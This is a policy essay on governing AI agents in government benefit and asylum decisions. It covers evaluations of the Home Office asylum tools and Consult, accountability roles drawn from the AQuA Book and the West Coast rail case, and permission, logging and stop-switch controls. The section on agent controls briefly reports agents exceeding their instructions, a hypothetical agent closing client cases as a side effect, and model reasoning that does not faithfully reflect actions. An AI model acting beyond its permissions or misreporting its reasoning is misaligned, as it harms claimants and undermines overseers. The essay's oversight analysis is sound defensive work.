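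Language models can also give different answers to the same input. The agency should therefore run each test file several times and count the files in which the recommendation changes. If it changed in 4% of files, about 1,600 claimants a year would get a recommendation that depended partly on chance. The Department for Transport averaged its results for generating themes over five runs. Its team also found that small changes to the instructions altered the results, and it had to rewrite the instructions and repeat the evaluation when it upgraded the model. The probabilities the model assigned to its answers were close to 100% even when human reviewers thought the answer was wrong, so they did not identify the doubtful answers as the team had hoped. The benefits agency should not assume that its agent can identify its own weak drafts.

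Next, a checker opens every page that a draft cites and confirms that the page exists and supports the statement. If the checker finds no invented citations in a random sample of 300 files, the agency can rule out, by the usual 95% standard, only rates above about 1%, which is 400 files a year. At a true rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would still contain no invented citations about one time in 20 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

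The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, divides three by the number of clean files to give the highest plausible rate of invented citations. To show that no more than 40 files a year contain one, the agency would need about 3,000 clean files. If a subgroup has only 30 files in the sample, a clean result is still consistent with a rate of nearly 10%. One invented citation among the 300 files would raise the limit for the whole caseload to about 1.6%, or more than 600 files a year.

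To find what a draft left out, someone has to read the file first, list the facts that should decide the claim, and then look for them in the draft. Checking the draft's citations does not reveal these omissions.

The last test measures how well officials perform when they use the agent. Because of automation bias, the agency cannot work this out from separate scores for the officials and the agent. One group of officials decides files with the agent's draft, and another decides the same files without it. Comparing their decisions with the panel's answers shows how often each group is wrong. Someone independent of the agent's developers should check the results.

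### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office ran a test of this last kind on its interview summariser and on a second tool, which answers officials' questions about conditions and policy in applicants' home countries. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials who had a tool with officials who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
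|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The time savings are plausible, although officials logged the data on their own cases and the Home Office chose offices because they were available, not because they were representative. The evidence on decision quality is much weaker. Reviewers checked a sample from each group, found that similar shares of decisions met the standard and concluded that the tools had not affected quality. The Home Office did not say how many decisions they checked.

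Even a review of every logged case could have missed a serious decline in sound decisions. Suppose that 95% of decisions made without the summaries were sound. With 95 cases decided without summaries and 334 with them, the smallest fall the pilot would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting was about eight percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a five-point fall, the Home Office would have needed about 430 cases in each group.

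The pilot also left out the cases that mattered most, because specialists had removed the faulty 9% of summaries beforehand. The evaluators therefore could not observe what officials do with a faulty summary. The designers had also chosen not to include references to the transcript, which made the summaries harder to check. The evaluators found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but they had too few cases to test every group.

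Users' opinions of the summaries are also uncertain. Only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase, so the 23% who were not fully confident were six people. Another six replied after the second phase, but the evaluators excluded their answers because there were so few. Officials said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people often cannot tell what has influenced them. A test with reversed or altered summaries would have given better evidence of any influence.

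The evaluators recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and evaluating the tools fully afterwards. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a campaign briefing, reports that the policy search tool was fully rolled out in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. When an MP asked about error rates that April, the minister cited only the 2024 pilot, according to Parallel Parliament. The day after the summary tool went live, the minister said the approach to its ongoing evaluation was still "being set out".

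Results have been worse in live use than in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports, from freedom of information responses, that specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Of these, 139 passed, 45 failed and 19 are unexplained. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. It may be lower if they concentrated on doubtful ones.

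That rate isn't directly comparable with the pilot's 9% because the marking has changed. In the pilot, a summary could fail for missing information. Now it fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it omits the most important facts, but a bad score on that alone can't fail it. The higher failure rate is a bad sign because the new marking is more lenient about omissions.

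From April to July 2026, the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The figure appears to be an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed the total. Officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, but Alsherif and Deen say officials do not have to check the AI's output against the original material. The Home Office says it has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

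### Sorting responses to public consultations

The evaluations of Consult were much larger, though an error in sorting consultation responses is usually less serious than one in an asylum case. The Incubator for AI, a UK government unit, built Consult to find common themes in responses to public consultations. Officials edit the list of themes, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more of them.

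*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test of Consult on a live consultation, using responses to the Scottish Government about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers divided the responses between them, checked the themes Consult had assigned and corrected them where necessary. They changed nothing in 60% of responses. The average F1 score was 0.76. This score is 1 when Consult and the reviewer choose the same themes, and falls when Consult misses a theme or adds one. For example, if Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

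Consult was poor at detecting when a theme was missing from its list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. When the reviewers rechecked these responses, they often found that Consult's original, longer list had covered the point. They concluded that they should have changed that list less.

A larger evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits, with 125 reviewers checking 87,738 responses. In the first phase, two people reviewed each of 17,000 responses, and their final themes were identical for 65% of them (F1 score 0.710). In the second phase, one person reviewed each of the other 70,738 responses and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% (F1 score 0.816). The Incubator concluded that reviewers' themes matched Consult's more closely than they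 matched each other's.

The study's design doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and the median review took 19 seconds, so some may have just accepted Consult's answer. The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. Results for responses from an organised campaign, which the Incubator analysed separately, suggest that the phase could matter a lot. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the human reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored 0.86.

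The Department for Transport's similar tool had a fairer test. Analysts sorted about 9,100 responses without seeing the tool's answers, and its F1 score against them was 0.75. On 720 other responses, where reviewers started from the tool's answers and corrected them, it scored 0.93. The two tests used different questions, so reviewers' tendency to accept the tool's answers may explain only part of the gap. The lower score is still the better guide to how closely the tool agrees with someone working independently. On some of the questions, the developers also found that the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. The Incubator may therefore be right about Consult, though its own evaluation doesn't establish this.

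The Incubator's test for disability bias was more convincing because its sample was large. Reviewers changed 27.0% of Consult's answers for people who reported a health condition or disability and 27.6% for those who did not.

Deciding which errors matter in a consultation is also difficult. The Incubator for AI argued that policymakers care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts, and found that themes moved half a place on average after review. But in the Scottish question that Makinson and colleagues used as an illustration, the reviewers' corrections swapped the top two themes, to which Consult had assigned 318 and 277 responses.

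The benefits evaluation ranked only themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses, so the ranking could not show whether Consult handled uncommon points well. This is a significant gap, because one response that identifies a legal flaw in a proposal may matter more than hundreds that repeat a familiar objection. The Department for Transport's tool looks for rare themes separately. Neither evaluation of Consult tested whether ministers would have chosen a different policy after a fully human analysis.

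### Testing an agent's route through a file

Consult follows a sequence that its developers fixed, so its evaluations did not need to test whether it chose the right steps. *Insights*, the Incubator's online collection of its work, listed five evaluations in July 2026, none of which tested an agent that plans its own steps. Four covered Consult or its underlying software. In one of these, on a call for evidence with 800 responses, officials still had to read every response to write the full report. The fifth, from May 2026, covered Extract, which turns planning documents into digital records. After research with more than 30 local planning authorities and an analysis of over 400 records, the evaluators estimated that Extract could cut the time spent creating records by about half. They also found that it was not suitable as an automated solution, because users had to review and correct its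 drafts.

Testers of the disability agent would have to record which documents it opened, which it requested and what it concluded. They could take 100 past files, remove a decisive hospital report from each and leave in a letter that mentions it. They would then count how often the agent requests the report and how often it recommends refusing the claim without it.

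## Giving each part of the analysis a responsible person

Suppose the disability agent never asks for the missing hospital report, and the agency refuses the benefit to someone who qualified. A policy team chose the question the agent answers. A technology company trained the language model, a contractor connected it to the agency's files, and staff wrote its instructions. Someone else tested the agent, a director approved it, and an official signed the refusal. Each of them can truthfully say that other people's work contributed to the mistake.

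So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to find anyone responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Bovens, in his 2007 paper on accountability, wrote that a court or parliament can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person for their own contribution. Holding the whole organisation to account suits a refused claimant, who should not have to work out which employee made the mistake before the agency corrects it. The agency also needs to know what each person contributed so that it can tell whose work has to change.

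Without that knowledge, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the harm. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, for which many people blamed the operators. They thought a valve had closed because a light on their control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. The official in the invented agency is in a similar position, signing the refusal with little time to check the draft and no control over the agent's instructions.

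Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that such gaps result from choices about software and organisation, that AI does not make them inevitable, and that an agency that leaves them open is negligent. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people treat the AI system as if it could bear some of it. The system can't, because penalties only work on someone who reliably wants to avoid them, and an operator can rewrite or delete whatever makes a system respond to a penalty. Responsibility therefore has to rest with people who have both real discretion and something to lose. Someone in a moral crumple zone doesn't meet both conditions, because they have plenty to lose but no discretion.

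The argument is convincing for contracts and job descriptions, which an agency controls, but less so for checking a system's output. Schmitz and Bryson also want people to be able to verify what a system produces, and they consider this always feasible in a bureaucracy. Their example is a system that highlights disputed points in two documents, which a person can check by looking at both. Confirming that a draft has left nothing important out of 300 pages takes much longer, and making someone responsible for the check does not give them the time to do it.

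### The West Coast rail competition

The British government's rules on responsibility for analysis grew out of a failed rail competition that used software far simpler than an AI agent. In January 2012, the Department for Transport invited bids to run trains between London and Glasgow for at least 13 years. Train operating companies have little capital, so the department could require a bidder's parent company to promise a loan in case the operator got into trouble. In August, the department announced that First Group had won. Virgin, the existing operator, challenged the decision in court, and the department discovered serious errors while preparing its defence. It cancelled the competition on 3 October, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012).

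The main modelling error was in the treatment of inflation. The department's model converted forecasts from each future year's prices to 2010 prices and never converted the results back, but officials read the results as if they were in future prices. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) found that the error had understated the loans by nearly 50%.

The model also assumed that a 1% fall in national income would reduce revenue by about 1.4%, although the department had told bidders it would use 1.8% when adjusting their forecasts. If the higher figure was right, the loans the department requested could have left about a 30% risk of default, against its target of 4.4%.

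The department had built the model to work out how it would share the risk of a recession with the operator. Around the start of 2012, somebody decided to use it to set the loans as well. The Laidlaw inquiry could not establish exactly when this happened or how senior the person was. The National Audit Office found that the model received no extra quality assurance for this new use. Witnesses told the inquiry about an internal review, but there was no record of a model audit. Bidders could not find the mistake either, because the department did not give them the model. Members of the project team knew that the model was not built for outside use and that bidders might challenge it.

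In June, a committee of senior officials departed from the department's published method and used its own judgement to set loans of £190 million for First and £40 million for Virgin. Within days, the department's law firm, Eversheds, raised concerns about the process with the project leader and the department's own lawyers. The engineering consultancy Atkins raised concerns about the loans or the related solvency tests at least three times. Nobody gave senior decision-makers a full explanation, and the minister who approved the award received an inaccurate account of how the committee had set the loans.

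Each adviser had a limited job. Atkins had no role in designing the loan method, Eversheds did not advise on its financial side, and the accountants Grant Thornton were told to use the existing model instead of building another. Laidlaw concluded that the department was responsible, not its advisers. But nobody inside the department knew about all of the work. The National Audit Office was surprised to find that no one senior person oversaw the competition. Project staff reported to different parts of the organisation, and four people had served as permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, in two years.

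The inquiry had limits. Sam Laidlaw, who led it, was the department's lead non-executive board member and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bid. The department also told the inquiry team not to ask officials about their personal accountability, because it was running separate personnel investigations. The report therefore explains in detail how responsibility got lost but does not name any official. Laidlaw also took no view on whether First would have won without the errors.

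Estimates of the cost of the cancelled West Coast franchise competition differ because they count different things. In December 2012, the National Audit Office put the cost of staff and advisers at £8.9 million so far, including £4.3 million for the reviews that followed the cancellation. Public Finance's *West Coast rail deal errors ‘to cost taxpayers £50m’* explains that this figure left out compensation to bidders. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that reimbursing all four bidders would cost an estimated £40 million. In UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*, Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, put the bill at £50 million "at the very least" and expected delays to investment in the line to add much more.

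After the cancellation, the heads of the civil service asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the top official at the Treasury, to review how departments check their models. His review, published as HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), covered hundreds of models and made eight recommendations. One was that each important model should have a single senior owner throughout its life. Officials who use a model's results in advice to ministers should summarise the checks and confirm that the owner considers this use appropriate. According to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the Treasury then set up a working group to write guidance.

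### The four roles in the AQuA Book

That guidance became the Analytical Quality Assurance Book, or AQuA Book. The second edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), written by a group of analysts from across the British government. It divides responsibility for any piece of analysis among four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis, explains what it is for and accepts it as fit for that purpose.
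- The analyst designs the work, carries it out, tests it and acts on what the assurer finds.
- The assurer reviews the analyst's tests, runs more if necessary and tells the approver whether the work is sound.
- The approver examines the evidence from both and confirms that the work has had suitable checks.

A team can fill a role, but one individual is accountable for it. On a quick or simple job, one person can hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. A department can set aside much of the book's advice if it explains why, but this rule is mandatory. The West Coast model shows why the rule is useful. Whoever wrote the conversion to 2010 prices may have thought it too obvious to mention, but an outsider would have had to ask what the units were.

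The assurer has to check that the analysis does what its specification requires (verification) and that it suits its planned use (validation). A model can pass verification for one job and still be unsuitable for another, so the guidance lists reuse among the factors that may call for new checks. The invented agency would face this problem if it bought an agent to summarise medical files and later let it recommend awards and refusals.

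The Government Analysis Function treats most AI as a "black box", meaning a model whose workings are too complicated to explain briefly or are hidden, including when a supplier keeps the software secret. An assurer can't follow the calculation, so more depends on the design and on subject experts who check the results. Analysts should plan how to test a model that someone else has trained, for example against cases with known answers, and consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. The approver is responsible for signing off that the project has dealt with the risks and ethical questions, and the commissioner may receive regular reports on the model's "health".

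This advice gives little help to an agency that wants to use an agent. Analysts "may" test a black box in live use but don't have to, and the guidance has no section on systems that choose their own steps. It may also have aged quickly. One contributor wrote in the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025) that large language models had improved significantly since the team began work.

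There is also no good evidence of how many errors the four roles prevent. The book says it has contributed significantly to changing how government checks analysis, but it gives no error rates. It also describes a mistake in the Department for Education's school funding allocations for 2024–25 that the department's quality assurance missed. The department commissioned and published an independent review, which praised the team for taking responsibility.

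### Who answers for the disability agent

The AQuA Book suits a piece of analysis that someone requests, reads and uses. The disability agent produces 40,000 analyses a year, more than any assurer could check. The agency can instead apply the book's four roles to each version of the agent, meaning each combination of model, instructions, tools and data. It also needs a fifth role for the official who decides each claim.

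| Question | Role | Person in the invented agency | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the question? | Commissioner | Head of disability policy | What the agent has to work out, which errors matter most and the pass mark |
| Who owns the agent? | Analyst | Agent owner in the operations division | Instructions, data, suppliers' work, routine tests and a record of every change |
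| Who checks it? | Assurer | Head of a testing unit outside that division | Independent tests of each version and a plain warning about its faults |
| Who accepts the risk? | Approver | Director of disability benefits | Putting a version into use, the limits on that use and the time officials get for review |
| Who decides the claim? | Official with decision authority | Named claims official | The outcome of one claim and the reasons for it |

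The agent owner holds the analyst role even if a contractor does all the programming. Canada's guide to agents has its own ownership rules, and in US agencies, whoever accepts the risk of a high-impact system must already sign for it. In a small agency, one person might be both commissioner and approver, though someone who asked for faster decisions may be too willing to accept the resulting errors. The assurer should not report to the agent owner or to anyone whose performance targets depend on the launch date.

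One wrong refusal shows whether the table works. A former warehouse worker with a spinal injury claims the benefit. A surgeon's letter on page 212 of her file says she can't sit for more than 20 minutes, but the scan is faint. The agent fails to read the letter, doesn't mention it and recommends refusal on the grounds that she could do office work. The official accepts the draft. A tribunal later reads the letter and awards the benefit.

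The official is accountable for the refusal and has to explain why nobody opened the letter. But nothing in the draft showed that the letter existed, and the official had about four seconds to read each page. If the agency's investigation ended there, the official would be a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

The investigators therefore read the assurer's report on that version of the agent. Suppose it warned that the agent missed a decisive page in 2% of files with faint scans. If a quarter of the agency's files contain such a scan, that is 10,000 files a year, and the agent would miss decisive evidence in about 200 of them. Suppose also that the director read the warning, approved the agent anyway and left the review time at 20 minutes. The assurer did the job properly. The director has to justify not paying for another ten minutes on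 each of those 10,000 files, so that officials could read the faint pages themselves. That would have taken 1,667 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time official.

With different facts, more of the responsibility would fall on someone else. If the assurer had tested only clean scans, the main failure would be the assurer's. If the agent owner had installed a new model after approval without telling anyone, the owner would have to answer for that. If the pass mark had covered only overall accuracy, the head of disability policy would be responsible for not asking anyone to count missing evidence. More than one of them can be at fault, and a fault in the director's decision does not clear an official who ignored a plainly visible letter.

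The example also shows that the table leaves out the mailroom, which made the faint scan. The agent owner could be responsible for the quality of everything the agent reads, but that is difficult when the records belong to a hospital or the tax authority. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) point out that agents connect to tools and databases across departments, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. The agent owner needs a named counterpart in each organisation that supplies records, and the two should agree in advance who corrects a bad record.

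### What a supplier can take on

Under the Government Analysis Function's Aqua Book, a department that uses outside organisations for analysis remains accountable for meeting the book's requirements, but outsiders can fill the analyst, assurer and approver roles. One company could build an agent, check it and approve it, as long as the people checking it were independent of those who built it. This would be a poor arrangement for a benefits agent because everyone involved would work for a company that wants the agent to go live. The agency should choose an assurer with no stake in the sale and keep the approver on its own staff.

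A contract can transfer tasks and some of the financial loss to a supplier. The supplier can build and host the agent, fix security faults, keep records and promise to pay for damage its mistakes cause. But it can't take over the agency's legal power to decide claims, its duties to give reasons and correct wrong refusals, or its accountability to Parliament. If the supplier pays the agency £5,000 for a fault, the warehouse worker still has no income until the agency changes its decision.

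The agency can perform those duties only if the contract gives it enough access. Its assurer needs to test the version that will handle real claims, using the agency's own test files rather than the supplier's examples, and to see which documents the agent opened as well as its final draft. The supplier should not see the test files or the correct answers beforehand, because it could adjust the agent to do well on them.

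The agency also needs notice before the supplier changes the model, so that it can repeat its tests, as the Department for Transport had to with its consultation tool. Suppose the benefits agency retests a new version on 600 old files. It already has the correct answers, but someone must spend an hour checking each new draft. Five checkers who can each spare 24 hours a week need five weeks. If the contract gives only two weeks' notice, the agency will spend three weeks using a version it has not finished testing, on about 2,300 claims. A right to keep the old version until the retest is complete would prevent this, although suppliers eventually stop supporting old models.

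Audit rights matter most after something has gone wrong. The agency should be able to get the record of what the agent did on a claim for at least as long as the claimant can appeal. The supplier should also tell the agency about faults it has found in other customers' systems that the agency's agent may share. These rights must extend to subcontractors. A contract with the firm that assembled the agent does not bind the company that trained the language model, so the firm must obtain matching rights from that company.

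A small agency may not get everything it asks of a supplier. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) describes an imbalance between technology providers, often large American companies, and the government's digital leaders. It recommends having someone who can see through the "hype". If a supplier refuses access for testing, the director should treat that as a reason to restrict the agent, perhaps to listing the documents in a file, or to buy a different one.

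An agency can also acquire AI without commissioning it. The guide notes that many ordinary software products now include AI in the background, where users may not notice it. An update to the invented agency's case-management software could start ranking or summarising claims before anyone had asked for that function, set a pass mark for it or tested it. Somebody has to read these products' release notes and be able to switch off new functions until they have an owner and an assurer.

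### When role charts become paperwork

An agency could fill in the whole table without changing anything. The West Coast competition had problems even though it had a programme board, an investment committee and a contract award committee, and the Major Projects Authority, a central government unit, reviewed it twice. The National Audit Office concluded that managers took too much comfort from checks with a limited scope. Internal auditors, for instance, were encouraged to look at governance and draw lessons afterwards, although they could have investigated problems during the competition. Laidlaw suggested that officials may have believed extra process would reduce the risk, but that replacing commercial judgement with process may have increased it.

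Schmitz and colleagues found a similar weakness in interviews with six German officials from six agencies. Compliance teams reviewed projects when they started or changed, and generally stopped once they had given approval. Some officials reduced the scope of their projects before consulting those teams. The sample is tiny, and the interviewees came from a course that Schmitz coordinated, but the pattern is a plausible danger for agents, which can change after approval whenever a supplier updates a model. The researchers want the departments that use agents to do more of the oversight themselves. However, their interviewees also reported that staff outside digital units often have very heavy workloads and see such duties as a burden. An assurer without time for the work would become another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

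Naming individuals could also encourage them to hide mistakes. In HM Treasury's 2013 review, some organisations said that consequences for pay or promotion made people take checks seriously. But the review also favoured a "no-blame" culture, and described a department whose modellers met regularly to explain past errors. An agency can combine the two by penalising people for skipping a required check or concealing a fault, but not for reporting their own errors. Analysts also need the power to say "no" when someone relies on a model more than its quality justifies, as several organisations told the reviewers.

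The National Audit Office wrote its May 2026 guide for audit and risk committees, which oversee a public body's controls. It suggests that they ask:

- whether accountability for safe, ethical and effective AI use is clear, including for AI inside other companies' products;
- whether the organisation has enough skill of its own, instead of treating AI as a purely technical or outsourced matter;
- whether it knows how it will use evidence to decide to stop, expand or redesign a pilot;
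- whether senior leaders actively make sure that legal, ethical and data protection duties "are being met in practice".

A confident director could answer yes to all the suggested questions without showing the committee any evidence. The invented agency's committee would learn more by asking when the assurer last delayed a version of the agent and what the director did about the most recent warning. If the assurer has never delayed a version, either the agent has been very good or the assurer has no real power, and the test reports should show which. The committee could also pick a recent wrong refusal and ask the five people in the table to explain their part in it, with their records in front of them.

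## Limiting what the agent can do and logging what it did

A director who approves the disability agent also accepts the risk of whatever it can do on the agency's computers. If one program both reads medical files and issues decisions, a misread letter could end someone's claim before any official sees it. The agency can avoid this by separating the two jobs. The AI agent reads files and writes drafts, and has no permission to change anything else. A separate program with no language model issues decisions and starts payments, but only after an official approves them.

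With this separation, deeper analysis doesn't give the agent any new power to act. The agency can install a better model, or ask the agent to recommend outcomes as well as summarise files, without changing what the agent is allowed to do. The agent may need permission to read more records, though. To compare a claimant's stated earnings with tax records, for example, it needs access to those records, which adds a privacy risk even though the agent can't act on them.

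People who rely on human helpers also keep planning apart from action. *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* (Downs) describes interviews that a British government team held with carers, advisers, teachers and charity workers. The team concluded that AI agents should separate planning from acting in time and place, and produce plans that people can inspect, pause or abandon before committing to anything. The interviews were about human help, so they support the general idea but don't show that any particular software works.

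### One claim, from file to payment

Suppose a former bus driver with epilepsy claims disability benefit from the invented agency.

1. The case system gives the agent a temporary credential, which lets it read this claimant's file, but no others, for two hours.
2. The agent has four tools. It can open a document, search the file, look up the official list of impairments and save a draft. It has no tool for sending email, browsing the web, changing a record or making a payment.
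3. The agent finds a letter that mentions a missing brain scan report. Requesting the report would send information about the claimant's health outside the agency, so the agent notes the gap in its draft, and a clerk decides whether to write to the hospital.
4. When the report arrives, the agent saves a new draft that recommends an award, with page references and a list of the documents it opened.
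5. The official reviews the evidence and approves one action, which is to pay this claimant £110 a week from 1 March. The approval works once and lapses if anyone changes the claimant, the amount, the date or the draft.
6. The payment program compares its instruction with the approval. If they match, it issues the decision letter and starts the payment under its own permission. If they don't, it stops and alerts the agent owner.

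The fifth step would offer much less protection if the official could approve "completing the case", because the agent's output would then determine what that meant. The agent must also have no access to the official's login, or it could approve its own drafts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, adds that people should not be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves, so a clerk who can't decide claims can't authorize an agent to decide them.

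IMDA also prefers limits that other software enforces over limits written into an agent's instructions. AI agents have exceeded their instructions, so telling the disability agent not to make payments is a much weaker safeguard than giving it no means of making them.

The payment program needs its own limit in case the approval check fails. The agency decides about 160 claims each working day, so a cap of 200 payments a day would rarely delay anyone. If the check broke overnight with 3,000 claims waiting, the failure would affect at most 200 claimants by morning.

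Two companies in IMDA's collection of case studies use parts of this design. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent receives only reference numbers. A disability agent would need more information than this because it has to read the medical evidence.

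The Bank of Singapore's system is a closer match. It reads customers' tax and property documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from, but it has no authority to make decisions. Staff check both the assessment of the documents and the finished memo. The benefits agency could copy this by asking an official to confirm the main medical facts before seeing the agent's recommendation. The companies supplied these accounts, which give no error rates.

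### Canada's two principles

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* groups such controls under two principles. Bounded autonomy means an agent works within tight, explicit limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope. Recoverability means staff can pause or stop the agent and quickly restore a safe state. Federal departments should give agents read-only access by default, and add the ability to edit or send only for the step that needs it.

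The Canadian government describes four levels of autonomy, using the example of arranging a meeting:

- Level 1 (assistive): the software suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations.
- Level 2 (semi-autonomous): the software proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval.
- Level 3 (high autonomy): the software books the meeting under delegated permission, logs what it did and notifies the user.
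- Level 4 (adaptive autonomy): the software also watches for changes and reschedules within set limits, referring exceptions to a person.

The disability agent would be at level 2 because an official approves its drafts. It would stay there however deeply it analysed a file, so the level is a poor measure of how much its advice affects a decision. IMDA's framework separates the actions an agent can take from its freedom to choose its own steps. The disability agent can take very few actions, but it has considerable freedom to decide which documents to open, which makes its errors harder to predict.

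Each agent in a Canadian department should have a named person accountable for it, and a delegate for absences. When that person leaves, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else has explicitly taken over. If the person accountable for the invented agency's agent resigned on a Friday without a successor, officials would have to handle Monday's 160 claims without the agent's drafts. But if the agent kept running, nobody would be responsible for noticing a fault.

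The stop switch has to be outside the agent, so that it works even when the agent is malfunctioning. The benefits agency could cancel the agent's credential, which would immediately end its access to files. The agency would also need a way to withdraw drafts the agent had already written. If officials were two days behind, about 320 drafts would be waiting for review. The Canadian government suggests measuring how long it takes to pause an agent, how long it takes to fix a problem and how many cases are affected. An agency can measure the pause time in a rehearsal.

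A hypothetical case in the Canadian guide shows why both principles are necessary. A service agent drafts replies to clients and routes their cases. During a busy period, it starts closing cases because certain actions in the ticketing system automatically mark them as resolved, and some clients get incomplete service. In the better version, the agent can only write drafts, any attempt to close a case pauses it and alerts staff, and employees have a tested way to reopen cases.

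Even in the better version, the agent triggers some closures as a side effect, although staff gave it no ability to change a case's status. Clients get full service only because staff spot the closures and reverse them. The benefits agency could have the same problem if saving a draft made its case-management software mark a claim as "assessed". Its testers therefore need to check what each permitted action sets off in connected systems. The guide's cases are illustrations and provide no evidence that these controls work in a real office.

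### What to record

Under the Canadian guidance, departments should record an agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot change. For each tool use, the log should include the tool's name, the type of information passed to it, the time and the outcome. Departments should record the information itself only when oversight, security or the programme's integrity requires it, because a complete log of a disability claim would be a second copy of someone's medical history.

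A log can contain too little detail to explain a mistake. In the warehouse worker's case, an entry showing only that the agent opened the surgeon's faint letter would wrongly suggest that it had considered the evidence. If the log also showed that the software had extracted only nine words from a full page, investigators could trace the fault to the scan. The agency could record page numbers and word counts without copying the letter into the log.

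The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the Australian government on technology, also wants agents to produce "transparent, auditable reasoning logs". These logs are useful for finding faults. When Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant, or assumed that it had to include everything it had received. But IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. An investigator should use the reasoning to decide where to look, and rely on the record of actions to establish what happened.

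If the disability agent uses a tool 60 times per claim, the log will grow by 2.4 million entries a year, which is more than anyone can read. So the agency needs automatic alerts for events such as an attempt to open another claimant's file or the same search repeated dozens of times. People can then read the full log for the flagged claims and for a random sample of others. An operating log doesn't replace the official record of reasons that a court would examine.

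### Australian, Singaporean and American guidance

Australia, Singapore and the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, all published or updated guidance on agents in mid-2026. On 4 June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced its addendum to Australia's technical standard for AI. Singapore's IMDA issued the current version of its guidance in May and updated it in June. The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), written for state and local government, covers agents that specialists build for non-experts to use, such as a chatbot that helps people apply for benefits. It does not cover buying a general chatbot for all staff.

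All three agree with Canada that somebody must own or oversee each agent, that agencies should limit the risks in advance, and that there must be a record of what the agent did. They differ more on when a person has to approve an action.

| Guidance | When a person approves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | Before an action changes a system, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible | Guidance, alongside a binding directive on automated decisions |
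| Digital Transformation Agency | At defined decision points, though people may otherwise watch and intervene | Best practice, alongside binding laws and policies |
| IMDA | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and others that the user chooses | Best practice for any organisation |
| Cressman | Where the agency finds that human review is essential | Goals for agencies to work towards |

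The Canadian and Singaporean guidance would both call for human approval before an agent awards or refuses disability benefit, since the decision changes a record and has serious effects. A request to a hospital would also need approval, because a letter can't be recalled once it is sent. The Australian position is less clear. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends approvals at defined points, but its example of human oversight is a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs by itself while people observe it and step in when necessary. That is a poor safeguard for benefit decisions, because a claimant may read a wrongful refusal before a supervisor notices and corrects it.

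None of these documents requires an agency to limit its agent. In *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the law firm CMS describes Singapore's framework as a best-practice guide. Cressman accepts that small teams may not meet every goal, and asks them to record what they can't address, why, and how they will close the gaps. In Australia, Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) recommends one accountable owner per agent, but its points on agency policy are explicitly optional for New South Wales agencies.

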